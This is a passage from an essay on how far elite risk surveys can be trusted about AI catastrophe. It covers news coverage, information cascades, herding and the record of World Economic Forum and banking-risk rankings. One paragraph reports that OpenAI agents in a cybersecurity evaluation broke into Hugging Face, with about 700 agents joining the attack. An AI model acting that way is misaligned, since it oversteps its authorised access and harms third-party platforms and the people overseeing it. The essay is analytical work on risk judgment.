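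A better test would use many risks over many years. For each risk, researchers would compare the yearly change in its severity score with the change in news coverage before the survey, and with an independent measure of harm, such as deaths or insured losses. If scores followed coverage even when harm stayed the same, that would be good evidence of distortion. For AI catastrophe, however, there are no losses to measure.

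### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI became a major news story. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from its competitor Anthropic, warning that the rush to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reported on 9 September that Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to build superintelligence first because the company believed it was the only responsible developer.

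Within a day, prominent researchers supported an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

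Coxon's resignation probably doesn't explain why AI became the top concern among AXA's experts, a result AXA announced five weeks later. AXA surveyed its 2025 panel between 14 May and 19 June in 2025. If the 2026 survey kept to the same calendar, its respondents had finished about three months before Coxon resigned.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August–22 September 2025 | Respondents answer the latest GRPS |
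| 14 January 2026 | The World Economic Forum and Allianz publish their results |
| 30 April–16 June 2026 | Foreign policy experts answer the Council on Foreign Relations survey |
| May–June 2026 (if AXA kept its 2025 calendar) | AXA's experts and the public answer |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 9–10 September 2026 | Reports of Coxon's resignation and the support for his warning |
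| 15 October 2026 | Ipsos and AXA publish their results |

The September coverage also came too late to affect the Allianz, GRPS and Council on Foreign Relations results, although earlier coverage might explain AI's rise in them. Ipsos attributes AI's rise in AXA's ranking to how fast AI is changing economies and societies, and to uncertainty about the effects. That is plausible, but the ranking alone can't confirm it.

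Polls of the public don't settle whether the warnings changed opinions either. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published by 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Showing that the news caused this worry would require an earlier result from the same question. Other polls from before September asked about extinction, loss of control or "concern" in general, and differences between their results could come entirely from the wording. AXA asks the public the same question every year, but its 2026 respondents probably also answered too early to show an effect.

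The next GRPS could provide a much better test. If the World Economic Forum used the same survey dates in 2026 as in 2025, the news broke two-thirds of the way through, with 28 days of answers before 9 September and 14 days from then on. The Forum would only have to compare the two groups. Suppose responses arrive at a steady rate and the panel is as large as last time, with about 868 people before the news and 434 after it. If 4% of the first group chose AI as the likeliest crisis of the coming year, the margin of error on the difference would be

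1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 × (1/868 + 1/434)) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. A jump from 4% to 7% would stand out. People who answer late may differ from people who answer early in other ways, so the Forum should check whether the same two groups differed in 2025, when there was no such news.

### Coverage as evidence

Even a clear jump would not prove that respondents had made a mistake. People learn about most dangers from the news, and the news in 2026 included real evidence about AI. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An executive who had thought such behaviour was science fiction had good reason to change her mind, and she would almost certainly have learned of the attack through the media.

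Coverage misleads when its volume is out of proportion to its evidence. Suppose an executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. She decides that a break-in like the one in July is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her odds should become 2 to 19, or about 10%. If she then reads two more articles about the same break-in and they contain no new facts, her estimate should stay at 10%. But if she treats each article as another incident, she will double her odds three times instead of once, reaching 8 to 19, or about 30%.

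Journalists also choose which evidence to report. They cover a researcher who resigns with a warning about extinction, but not a colleague who thinks the danger is small and stays. In a company with many researchers, a resignation like Coxon's might happen even if a catastrophe were very unlikely, so outsiders can learn only a limited amount from it. It is still better evidence than a questionnaire answer, because Coxon had worked at two leading developers and presumably meant what he said, since he gave up his job.

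Christiano's support was a second piece of evidence if he had reached his opinion through his own work, but much of it was the same evidence again if he had mainly been persuaded by the same facts as Coxon. This problem is worse in surveys, which count thousands of opinions without recording where any of them came from.

### How a queue of sensible people can go wrong

*Herding* means adopting a judgment because others hold it, without independent evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how it can arise even among rational people.

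Suppose executives decide one after another whether to put AI on their company's list of serious threats. Before anyone investigates, AI is as likely to belong there as not. Each executive investigates privately, and her finding is right two times in three. She can see earlier executives' decisions but not their findings. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she goes with her own finding.

1. The first executive finds that AI is a serious threat and lists it. The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour.
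2. The second finds the same and lists it too, which makes the odds 4 to 1.
3. The third finds that AI is not a serious threat. Her finding halves the odds to 2 to 1, but they still favour listing it, so she does.
4. The fourth can work out that the third would have listed AI whatever she had found. The third decision therefore tells him nothing, and he is in exactly the position she was in. He lists AI as well, and so does everyone after him.

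This is an *information cascade*. Even if a hundred executives agree, only the first two findings had any influence, so the chance that AI is a serious threat is still 80%.

The first two findings are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the process begins again with the next two people. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one in five, and adding more executives doesn't lower that chance. If 101 executives had instead voted in secret according to their own findings, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

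Respondents to elite risk surveys answer separately and can't see one another's answers. This is a strength, because it makes cascades less likely within a survey. But cascades could still form between surveys, because last year's ranking is public when people answer this year's. Respondents also meet at conferences, read the same consultants' reports and work for the same employers. AXA reports that 82% of its 3,595 experts in 2025 worked at AXA itself, mainly in risk management. Those almost 3,000 colleagues may well have read the same internal briefings about AI.

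Organisers also borrow from each other. For its earlier report, the United Nations reviewed over 40 other risk reports and consulted institutions to list more than 100 possible risks, then cut the list to 28. This is a sensible way to avoid omissions, but it means that the several organisations that list AI did not each identify it independently.

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that one piece of public news can reverse a cascade, because everyone in it knows how little evidence is behind the consensus. A sudden jump like AI's rise from 10th to 2nd in the Allianz Risk Barometer could be the result of a cascade, but it could also be the result of thousands of risk managers each watching their own company start using AI that year.

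### Reputation

People may also follow the crowd to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein consider managers whose employers can't directly observe their ability. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusions because they receive real information, while less able managers receive noise and reach scattered ones. Employers therefore take agreement with other managers as a sign of ability. A manager can gain by ignoring their own evidence when it contradicts the others' decision, and if that decision turns out badly, everyone shares the blame.

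A company's head of risk faces similar incentives. If she leaves AI out of her report to the board and an AI system then causes a large loss, the board will ask why she missed something that every competitor had listed. If she includes it and nothing happens, hardly anyone will remember. She therefore has reason to list AI even if she privately thinks the danger is exaggerated.

Career incentives to agree with other people should be weaker in a survey, because no employer is likely to reward or punish an individual answer. A risk manager might still copy her answer from the report she has already written for the board. This seems most likely in surveys about company risks, such as the Allianz Risk Barometer. Few companies have an official position on whether AI will end human civilisation, so respondents would have less to copy in a survey about catastrophe.

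Reputation could also have the opposite effect. For years, an executive who talked about human extinction risked looking eccentric, so some may have kept quiet about real fears. If so, the support of well-known researchers in September 2026 would have made those fears safer to admit, and a later rise in reported concern would partly reflect fears that executives already had.

Kuran and Sunstein combined these ideas with availability in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an *availability cascade*, people who express a fear make it easier for others to think of, and therefore more believable. More people then express it, some because it now seems true and some because they don't want to appear callous. Activists and politicians can start the process deliberately. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around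 a chemical waste dump. They argue that public alarm there in the late 1970s grew far beyond what the health evidence supported.

The events of September 2026 followed a similar course, from one man's warning to endorsements by famous colleagues and then a national opinion poll. But an accurate warning would spread the same way, so the number of people repeating it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Kuran and Sunstein accept that availability cascades sometimes draw attention to real dangers that people had neglected. To find out whether this one did, one would have to look at the evidence behind the first warnings.

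### Seeing other people's answers

Experiments show that seeing other people's answers can make people agree more without improving their judgment. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in a year. The students, in groups of 12, guessed five times on each question and earned money for accuracy. Between guesses, some saw the group's average or everyone's individual guesses, and others saw neither.

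Students who saw the others' guesses moved towards them, which narrowed the spread without a matching fall in the group's collective error. They also became more confident, although they had learned only what equally uninformed people thought. An outsider who saw the final guesses would have taken the narrow spread as a sign that the group knew the answer.

Later work found that influence can make a group's guesses more accurate under some conditions. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, arranged people in networks where each saw the guesses of only a few others. When nobody was more central than anyone else, the average guess improved, because people who were close to the truth tended to revise less and so pulled the others towards them. When one person was at the centre, the result depended heavily on whether that person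 was right.

Elite opinion about AI seems closer to the second arrangement, since a few company heads and famous scientists reach an enormous audience. It is also unclear whether people with accurate views of catastrophe would hold them more firmly than others hold theirs. In the experiments, people near the truth often had some relevant knowledge, but on AI catastrophe the most stubborn people could be the best informed or just the most committed.

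### The agreement of 241 language models

A study of AI systems gives an example of answers that agree without being independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023. He asked each model five times at each level of reasoning it offered.

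| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

If the models were independent experts, the standard error of their average would be 4.6 ÷ √241, or 0.3 percentage points, which would put the experts' typical view between about 9.6% and 10.8%. No panel of human specialists has produced an estimate nearly that precise on this question.

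Kauk rejects this reading. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included published surveys on the same question. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, and the methods developers use to shape models' behaviour may have narrowed the range of answers further. Adding a thousand more models with the same sources would shrink the margin of error but add little evidence.

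Newer models also agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released later, but the newer models did not give higher estimates. The closer agreement could simply mean that the models' training data had become more alike, whereas among human experts it might suggest that a debate was moving towards an answer.

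Some differences between the models are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk says capable models may partly draw on knowledge of what they can do, but his data can't show this. He suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether they still give the same answers.

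A panel of risk managers who read the same newspapers and industry reports could resemble Kauk's language models more than it resembles a thousand separate investigations, even though executives also have their own experiences to draw on. The size of the panel would then make its ranking look more reliable than it is.

### How to test for herding

Nobody appears to have directly tested for herding in an elite risk survey. The evidence comes from theory, from students guessing facts about Switzerland, and from similarities between panels that could have other causes. Herding could therefore explain much of AI's rise in the rankings or almost none of it.

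The World Economic Forum could find out cheaply. It could show last year's ranking to a random half of its panel before they rate the risks, and show the other half nothing. With about 1,100 people rating severity and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference in AI's score would be

1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/550 + 1/550) ≈ 0.18 points

which is worth three or four places in the ten-year ranking. Many respondents will already have seen last year's ranking, so the experiment would underestimate its influence. The Forum could reduce that problem by showing a third group the ranking with AI's true position from a different year or horizon, such as 30th instead of 5th, clearly labelled. If the people who saw "30th" gave AI lower ratings than those who saw "5th", their ratings would depend partly on what they thought their peers believed.

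## Have past rankings matched what happened?

If the risks that executives and officials ranked highest in 2007 or 2019 went on to do the most damage, their current opinion of AI would deserve some weight, even if news coverage and other people's views helped form it. Their record is mixed, and how good it looks depends a great deal on the scoring method.

### How to score a ranking

Anyone scoring a past ranking has to decide how many years of later events to count. The World Economic Forum's 2015 and 2019 panels both looked ten years ahead, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 falls within both periods. The 2015 panel ranked "Interstate conflict with regional consequences" first by likelihood, but the risk had dropped out of the top ten by *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019), so only the 2015 panel gets credit for the invasion.

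The scorer also needs a definition of "happened". The Society of Actuaries' *Glossary of Risks* (2011) describes a "blow up in asset prices" as a collapse in the value of assets such as housing and shares that fuels a recession, which is fairly easy to date. The nearest entry in the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) is "unsustainably overpriced assets", which at least one economist could probably identify in any year. The same edition's definition of interstate conflict includes trade and currency wars, so a lenient scorer could have counted the American and Chinese tariffs of 2018, even though they involved no fighting.

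False alarms matter as well as misses when judging past rankings. A forecaster who predicts rain every day will never miss a storm, but nobody learns anything from the forecasts.

Finally, the scorer has to compare the result with chance. Suppose 3 of the 33 risks on a list materialise, and someone has picked the top five by drawing names from a hat. There are 28 places outside the top five, so the probability that all three risks fall outside it is

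(28 ÷ 33) × (27 ÷ 32) × (26 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.60

If three of the 33 risks materialise, a top five chosen at random contains at least one of them about 40% of the time. If ten materialise, the figure rises to 86%. One success in each year's top five may therefore show only that bad things happen often.

### The financial crisis

The World Economic Forum's best-known success is its warning about asset prices in January 2007, some months before the American mortgage market collapsed. Its report, *Global Risks 2007* (2007), covered 23 risks. It estimated likelihoods from past data where enough existed, but relied on expert judgment for most of them. Asset price collapse was among the top five risks for both likelihood and impact. The experts had good reason for concern, because house prices in most mature markets had doubled in real terms over ten years and had never been higher relative to incomes.

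The probability they gave was modest, though. SpaceDaily's *Risk To World Economy Rises From Climate And Disease* reports that they put a collapse in asset prices costing more than a trillion dollars near the bottom of the 10–20% band, which means they saw a better than 80% chance that no such collapse would happen within a decade. One collapse doesn't prove them wrong, but a reader who remembers only that asset prices were "in the top five" will think the warning was much more confident than it was.

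The other four risks in the 2007 top five for likelihood were a breakdown of critical information infrastructure (ranked first), an oil price shock, a hard landing for China's economy, and chronic disease in rich countries. Oil prices reached a record in 2008. Over the following ten years, China's growth slowed without a crash, and no breakdown of information infrastructure caused damage on a global scale. Chronic disease is an ongoing condition, so a scorer could count its ranking as right or wrong.

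That makes two or three hits out of five. Comparing this with chance requires scoring the rest of the list too. A lenient scorer could count the war in Syria, the collapse of the Libyan state, upheaval across the Middle East, the terrorist attacks in Paris, the Haiti earthquake, the floods in Pakistan and the 2009 swine flu pandemic. With asset prices and oil, that comes to nine of the 23 risks, so five risks drawn at random would include about 2.0 that happened, on average (5 × 9 ÷ 23). Counting chronic disease as well raises the experts' hits to three and the number expected by chance to 2.2. A stricter scorer would get different totals, but it would be hard to get a result far above chance from this list.

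The 2008 edition is weaker evidence of foresight because it came later. Insurance-Canada.ca's *2008* (2008) gives the edition's release date as 9 January 2008, when banks had already been short of cash for months. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks 2008* (2008) expressed the fear that this "liquidity crunch" would cause an American recession within twelve months. Economists later dated the start of that recession to December 2007.

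Asset price collapse ranked first for both likelihood and impact in 2009 and 2010. World share prices hit their lowest point in March 2009 and rose for most of the next decade, so the panel was most worried about a collapse just after the worst of it. In 2012 and 2013, "major systemic financial failure" ranked first by impact, but no failure on the scale of 2008 followed in the next ten years.

### Pandemic, war and inflation

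By the end of the 2010s, the Forum was asking around a thousand people to rate a list of 30 risks. The two surveys before Covid-19 used the same list and rating scales for likelihood and impact, which makes them easy to compare.

| Event | When the experts answered | List and question | Result before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–09 | Before January 2007 | 23 risks; bands for probability and losses, over ten years | Asset price collapse in the top five for likelihood and for impact |
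| Covid-19, from December 2019 | 6 Sept–22 Oct 2018 and 5 Sept–22 Oct 2019 | 30 risks; ratings from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, over ten years | Infectious disease 10th by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood, both times |
| Inflation surge, 2021–23 | Same two surveys | Same | Outside both top tens, both times |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Same two surveys | Same | Interstate conflict outside both top tens, both times |

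The second of these surveys closed about two months before doctors in Wuhan began reporting cases of an unfamiliar pneumonia. Its respondents can still reasonably defend their likelihood ranking. They put extreme weather first, and extreme weather happens every year. If a severe pandemic had a 20% chance of occurring within ten years, it belonged well below extreme weather, even though one arrived soon afterward.

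Their judgment of impact is harder to defend. They expected infectious disease to do less harm than cyberattacks, water crises or human-made environmental disasters such as oil spills. Covid-19 killed many millions of people and, within months, shut down much of the world economy, which is far more harm than any cyberattack or oil spill has caused.

The Forum's writers had been more worried than its respondents. *Going Viral* (2019), a chapter of the World Economic Forum's 2019 report that was published separately, argued that changes in how people live had raised the risk of a devastating natural outbreak. Business leaders seem to have been less worried still. In the Forum's survey of executives, infectious disease rose 28 places to 2nd in the first half of 2020, according to *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020), so it must have been 30th the year before.

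A random ranking of the 30 risks would have put infectious disease, interstate conflict and inflation all outside the top ten for likelihood with probability (20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28), or 28%. The panel also put none of the three in its top ten, which is disappointing but compatible with some skill. These shocks are also an unfair sample, because people remember them for being surprises, and the panel was bound to do badly on risks chosen that way.

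The panel deserves little credit for most of its successes because they were easy to predict. Its 2019 top ten for likelihood included extreme weather, natural disasters, cyberattacks, data theft, biodiversity loss and water crises, all of which were already happening and almost certain to continue. A respondent could get these right by assuming that the next ten years would resemble the last ten, but that assumption doesn't help in judging the likelihood of something that has never happened.

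### Rankings that follow events

After each shock, the panel ranked the risk higher. Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change* (2021) reported that infectious disease ranked 10th by impact in the last survey before Covid-19 and 1st in the next one. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that the more than 650 respondents also put it among the leading threats for the next two years. That was reasonable in the middle of a pandemic, but the survey added little because the danger was already obvious.

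The Forum has seen the same pattern with war. Shine and Atkinson (2025), in *How have the world's risks changed in the past 20 years*, write that conflict has climbed the rankings when wars are under way, as it did in 2014 and 2015 during the fighting in eastern Ukraine and Syria. They also report that Samir Saran, president of an Indian think tank, said at Davos that he saw a "slightly optimistic skew" in the panel's view of economic risks. The ten-year rankings in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* fit his remark. The panel ranked inflation 32nd out of 33 risks, three years after it had reached its highest level in about four decades in many rich countries, and ranked the bursting of an asset bubble 30th.

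One possible exception is the rise of interstate conflict from 24th in 2010 to 7th in 2011. The Forum's twenty-year review suggests that this was "perhaps in part" because the Syrian civil war began in March 2011. But the Forum releases its reports in January, so the 2011 panel had answered before the war broke out. Either the panel sensed trouble coming or the rise had another cause, such as a change in how the Forum described the risk.

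Such changes make comparisons over many years unreliable. The list had 23 risks in 2007, 36 in 2009, 50 in 2013 and 30 in 2019. "Unmanageable inflation or deflation" was on it in 2013, but the organisers left out both risks in 2014, so the panel couldn't warn about either that year. Inflation and deflation returned as separate entries in 2015.

The World Economic Forum's own reviews don't try to score the rankings. *How have global risks evolved?* (2015) says the Global Risks report was "never intended as a crystal ball", then gives examples of concerns that came true. *9 years of the Global Risks report* (2015) acknowledges that ranking infrastructure breakdown first in 2007 may have looked like an anomaly, but points out that infrastructure breakdown and cyberattacks were back in the top five by 2014. This shows that a later panel shared the earlier one's worry, but not that the event took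 place.

The twenty-year review is more thorough. It gives each risk's average ten-year rank and how much that rank has varied, but it doesn't compare the ranks with a list of what happened. It describes heightened concern about conflict as "validated" by the invasion of Ukraine, without mentioning that interstate conflict was outside both top tens in 2019 and 2020.

### What bankers feared before 2008

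Bankers should have had a better chance of foreseeing the financial crisis than a general panel, because it began in their own industry. The Centre for the Study of Financial Innovation (CSFI), a London think tank, has asked them about their worries since the 1990s in a survey called Banking Banana Skins. In 2005 and 2006, the top risk in the survey was "too much regulation".

Regulators disagreed, ranking excessive regulation 20th in the 2005 survey, according to Euromoney's *Survey pinpoints risk in currency, hedge funds and commodities*. The magazine also quotes Hans Geiger, a Zurich banking professor, who thought everyone was too preoccupied with new capital rules. He expected the main danger to come from the business cycle and market liquidity (how easily banks and investors can sell what they own), and two years later he turned out to be right.

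CSFI's *Banking Banana Skins 2008* (2008) collected 376 responses in February and March 2008, when the crisis was well under way but Lehman Brothers had not yet failed. Bankers gave 59% of them. Respondents rated 30 risks for severity, and the results looked very different from those of 2006:

| Risk | Rank in 2006 | Rank in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | Not listed | 1 |
| Credit risk | 2 | 2 |
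| Credit spreads | Not listed | 3 |
| Derivatives | 3 | 4 |
| Macroeconomic trends | 14 | 5 |
| Too much regulation | 1 | 8 |
| Management incentives | 26 | 17 |
| Too little regulation | 30 | 29 |

The bankers surveyed in 2006 deserve some credit. Their top three risks included bad loans and derivatives (the contracts through which banks had spread the risk of those loans), both of which were central to the crisis. John Hitchins of PricewaterhouseCoopers, which sponsored the survey, noted that some respondents had commented that defaults could make money hard to borrow, and many had worried that nobody could tell where the risks were ending up. He suggested that "maybe the last survey did get it right after all".

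That is generous, because a reader of the 2006 survey would have had to pick those comments out from all the others, with no reason to do so until the crisis came. The survey's organisers had not listed liquidity as a separate risk, so respondents couldn't have ranked it first. In the spring of 2008, when the banking system was in serious trouble, respondents still ranked "too little regulation" second from last.

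In CSFI's *Banking Banana Skins 2010*, the organisers admitted that earlier surveys "didn't always get it right". They asked readers not to blame them for regulation ranking first, because that was what the industry felt. By then, political interference had entered the ranking in 1st place and too much regulation had risen back to 3rd, according to Newswire.ca's *Political interference 'now the greatest risk facing the global banking* (2010). Regulation was top again in CSFI's *Banking Banana Skins 2014*.

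Bankers knew a great deal about banking, but regulation cost them money every year, and few of them had experienced a collapse of the whole system. Executives at AI companies may be in a similar position. They know more than almost anyone about their systems, but they also have to deal with lawsuits, competitors and new laws this year.

### The strongest evidence in favour

The best support for the Forum's panels comes from *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013), by network scientists at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They compared the likelihood scores of all 50 risks in the Forum's 2013 report, which more than a thousand experts had helped to produce, with a history of events they had compiled themselves. Because they covered every risk on the list, they could not select only the ones the experts had rated accurately.

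For each risk, they decided whether it was "active" or "inactive" in each month from January 2000 to December 2012. This gave them 50 × 156, or 7,800, data points. They converted the experts' average score for each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, into a probability:

**probability over ten years = (score − 1) ÷ 4**

A score of 3 becomes a 50% chance over ten years, and a score of 4 becomes 75%. Spread evenly over 120 months, these give an inactive risk about a 0.6% and 1.2% chance, respectively, of becoming active in any given month. A similar formula with one adjustable number gave the chance that an active risk would stay active for another month.

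The researchers then calculated how probable the recorded history was under different models. They used the *log-likelihood*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a model assigns to that whole history. It is always negative here, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Model | What determines a risk's chance of becoming active | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same numbers for every risk | −437.1 |
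| Expert scores | The risk's score, read as a ten-year probability | −420.1 |
| Expert scores with links | The score, plus the influence of connected risks that are already active | −415.6 |

The gap of 17 between the uniform model and the expert scores means that the recorded history was e¹⁷, or about 24 million, times more probable under the model that used the scores. Adding the links between risks, which also came from the experts, made it another 90 times more probable.

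The researchers also tried stretching or shrinking the probabilities to see whether a different conversion would fit better, but the best version improved the log-likelihood by only 0.02%. They concluded that the average scores were "excellent estimates" of the probability of each risk over ten years, and described the experts' assessments as a nearly perfect forecast.

To check whether the result depended on the exact scores, they refitted the model ten times, each time moving every score at random within one standard deviation. The log-likelihood changed by at most 1%, or about 4. That is almost as big as the improvement from adding links, but much smaller than the improvement from using the scores instead of the uniform model.

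### Memory or foresight

The history ends in 2012 and the scores are from the 2013 report, so the result is not a forecast. If you ask football fans at the end of a season how likely each team is to win a match, their answers will fit that season's results very well. Those answers may also help predict the next season, but you can't tell how much until it has been played.

The experts had just lived through the thirteen years in question, so they could give each of the 50 risks its own number after seeing how often it had occurred. They gave their highest likelihood score to severe income disparity, which they had been reading about for years and which is active 90% of the time in the fitted model. The uniform model's parameters came from the same history, but it treated all the risks alike, including ones as different as income inequality and geomagnetic storms.

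Much of the fit may come from distinguishing chronic problems from sudden ones. Chronic government deficits, rising greenhouse gas emissions and water shortages are active more than half the time in the simulations. Almost anyone could say that these are more likely to be happening in a given month than a solar storm that damages power grids. The scores would be more impressive if they also separated the sudden risks that happened from those that didn't, but the published comparison mixes chronic and sudden risks. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that a model with separate rules for chronic and sporadic risks might be more accurate.

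The history also depends on judgment. The researchers compiled it from news, magazine and academic articles, Wikipedia, and websites found through Google searches. They had to decide the month when something like "pervasive entrenched corruption" became active or stopped. Heavy coverage of a risk would have made the experts more likely to give it a high score and given the researchers more evidence that it was active. The scores and the history could then agree even where both were wrong.

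Hits were easy to get by chance because so many risks were active. In the simulations, about 14 of the 50 risks are active in a typical month, so a top five drawn at random would include at least one of them about 82% of the time.

The conversion formula works badly for unlikely events, which matters most for AI. A probability of 1% requires an average score of 1.04, as when 96 of every 100 respondents choose 1 and the other four choose 2, and real panels don't answer like that. On the Forum's 2020 chart, all 30 risks have likelihood scores of roughly 2.5 or more. The formula would turn these into ten-year probabilities of at least 37%, even for the use of weapons of mass destruction on a scale that causes international crises. Applying it to a rating for AI catastrophe would probably give a very high probability, mostly because respondents avoid the bottom of the scale.

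AI was not among the 50 risks. The closest were unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology and of new life science technologies, the failure of critical systems, and massive digital misinformation.

The group's later work doesn't fill these gaps. In *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (2018), Niu, Moussawi and colleagues applied the model to the Forum's reports from 2013 to 2017. They report that the version with links had outperformed 60 alternatives. They also describe the group's earlier tests of how well anyone could predict an artificial model of fires spreading between houses, even with the right model and a long history.

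Niu and colleagues are more cautious about the experts than the 2013 paper. They write that crowds can often judge which of several risks is more likely, but are usually less precise about how likely each one is. This is why they fit the conversion to past events instead of taking the scores at face value. If they are right, a panel that ranks AI above inflation may tell us something about their order, but researchers still need a history of similar events to turn the panel's scores into probabilities, which they can supply for recurring risks but not for an AI catastrophe.

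Their main results describe where the world would end up if nobody acted on the risks. Nobody can check these against events, because governments and companies do act. A better test has since become possible, because the ten-year periods covered by the reports from 2013 to 2016 have ended or nearly ended. Researchers could ask people who haven't seen the old scores to record what happened, then repeat the comparison. If the scores still beat the uniform model by a wide margin, for sudden risks as well as chronic ones, that would be good evidence of foresight.

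### Warnings that prevent disasters

Some warnings look like false alarms because people acted on them. In the 1990s, programmers realised that many computers stored years as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars, by common estimates, finding and repairing affected systems. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, so a scorer would have to record the "Y2K" warnings as a false alarm, even though the repairs may have prevented the failures.

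Precautions can make an accurate warning look exaggerated. Suppose a panel warns of ten dangers, each with a 40% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acts. The warnings lead people to take precautions that cut each chance to 10%, so on average one disaster happens instead of four. Someone who compares the panel's 40% with the one disaster in ten will conclude that it exaggerated fourfold, even though its estimates were right and its warnings prevented three disasters.

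Something like this may have happened with the Forum's risks. Its 2007 report says that fears of a pandemic had led to a major effort to improve the world's ability to identify and isolate new diseases. Niu and colleagues mention that risks sometimes leave the Forum's list because governments and industry have responded to them. Warnings can also cause the harm they predict. For example, if enough bankers expect a shortage of cash, they will stop lending to each other and cause one.

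Anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the predicted disaster, so this argument needs evidence. With Y2K, for example, sceptics point to countries such as Italy, which prepared late and still had few problems. Others reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone. Tests done during the repairs gave more direct evidence. Engineers set the clocks of test systems forward and some of the systems failed, so they knew the fault was real before the date arrived.

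For AI, the equivalent is to test systems for dangerous behaviour and see whether safeguards stop it. If a decade passes without a catastrophe, the results of these tests will be better evidence of whether the people who worried were mistaken than the fact that no catastrophe occurred. A survey could help by asking respondents how likely a catastrophe is if companies and governments carry on as they are, and how likely it is given what respondents expect them to do. The Forum has never required its respondents to specify which of these they meant.

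### Events without precedent

Even an excellent record on storms, recessions and wars would be weak evidence that a panel is good at judging AI. People can estimate how often recessions happen by remembering past ones, but to estimate the chance that humans will permanently lose control of AI, they need to understand how the systems work, what their makers are likely to do, and whether anyone could intervene.

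The Forum's record on new technology is too short to help much. The first edition, in 2006, listed nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields, "pervasive computing" and the convergence of technologies. Nanotechnology was still on the list in 2013, and it has not caused a global disaster. In 2019 and 2020, AI shared an entry with geo-engineering and synthetic biology, which ranked outside both top tens. In 2024, AI had its own entry and ranked 6th among risks over the next ten years, so that ranking can't be fully assessed until 2034.

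Waiting until 2034 may do little to show which experts' forecasts are better. Suppose one expert thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe in any ten-year period is 0.1%, and another thinks it is 5%. If ten years pass safely, the first expert gave that outcome a 99.9% chance and the second gave it 95%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the first is 99.9 ÷ 95, or about 1.05, so an observer who had trusted the two equally would trust the first only slightly more. At that rate, it would take about 460 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of 10 to 1 in the first expert's favour.

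## How accurate are executives and officials when they give probabilities?

Probabilities are easier to score than ranks, and researchers have collected many thousands of probability estimates from political experts, security officials and finance chiefs. Most of these people were far too confident. They were better at judging which of two events was more likely than at judging how likely either was.

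### Political experts

The best-known study of this kind is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them.

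On average, the experts did worse than if they had assigned each of the three possible answers a probability of one third. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the outcomes they called certain did not. Specialists were barely more accurate on their own subject than well-read people from other fields, and simple rules such as "assume that recent trends will continue" beat both groups.

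The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their job or years of experience. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions predicted better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Experts in demand with the media also tended to be more overconfident than lesser-known colleagues, which is a concern for surveys that choose people partly for their prominence.

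### Security officials

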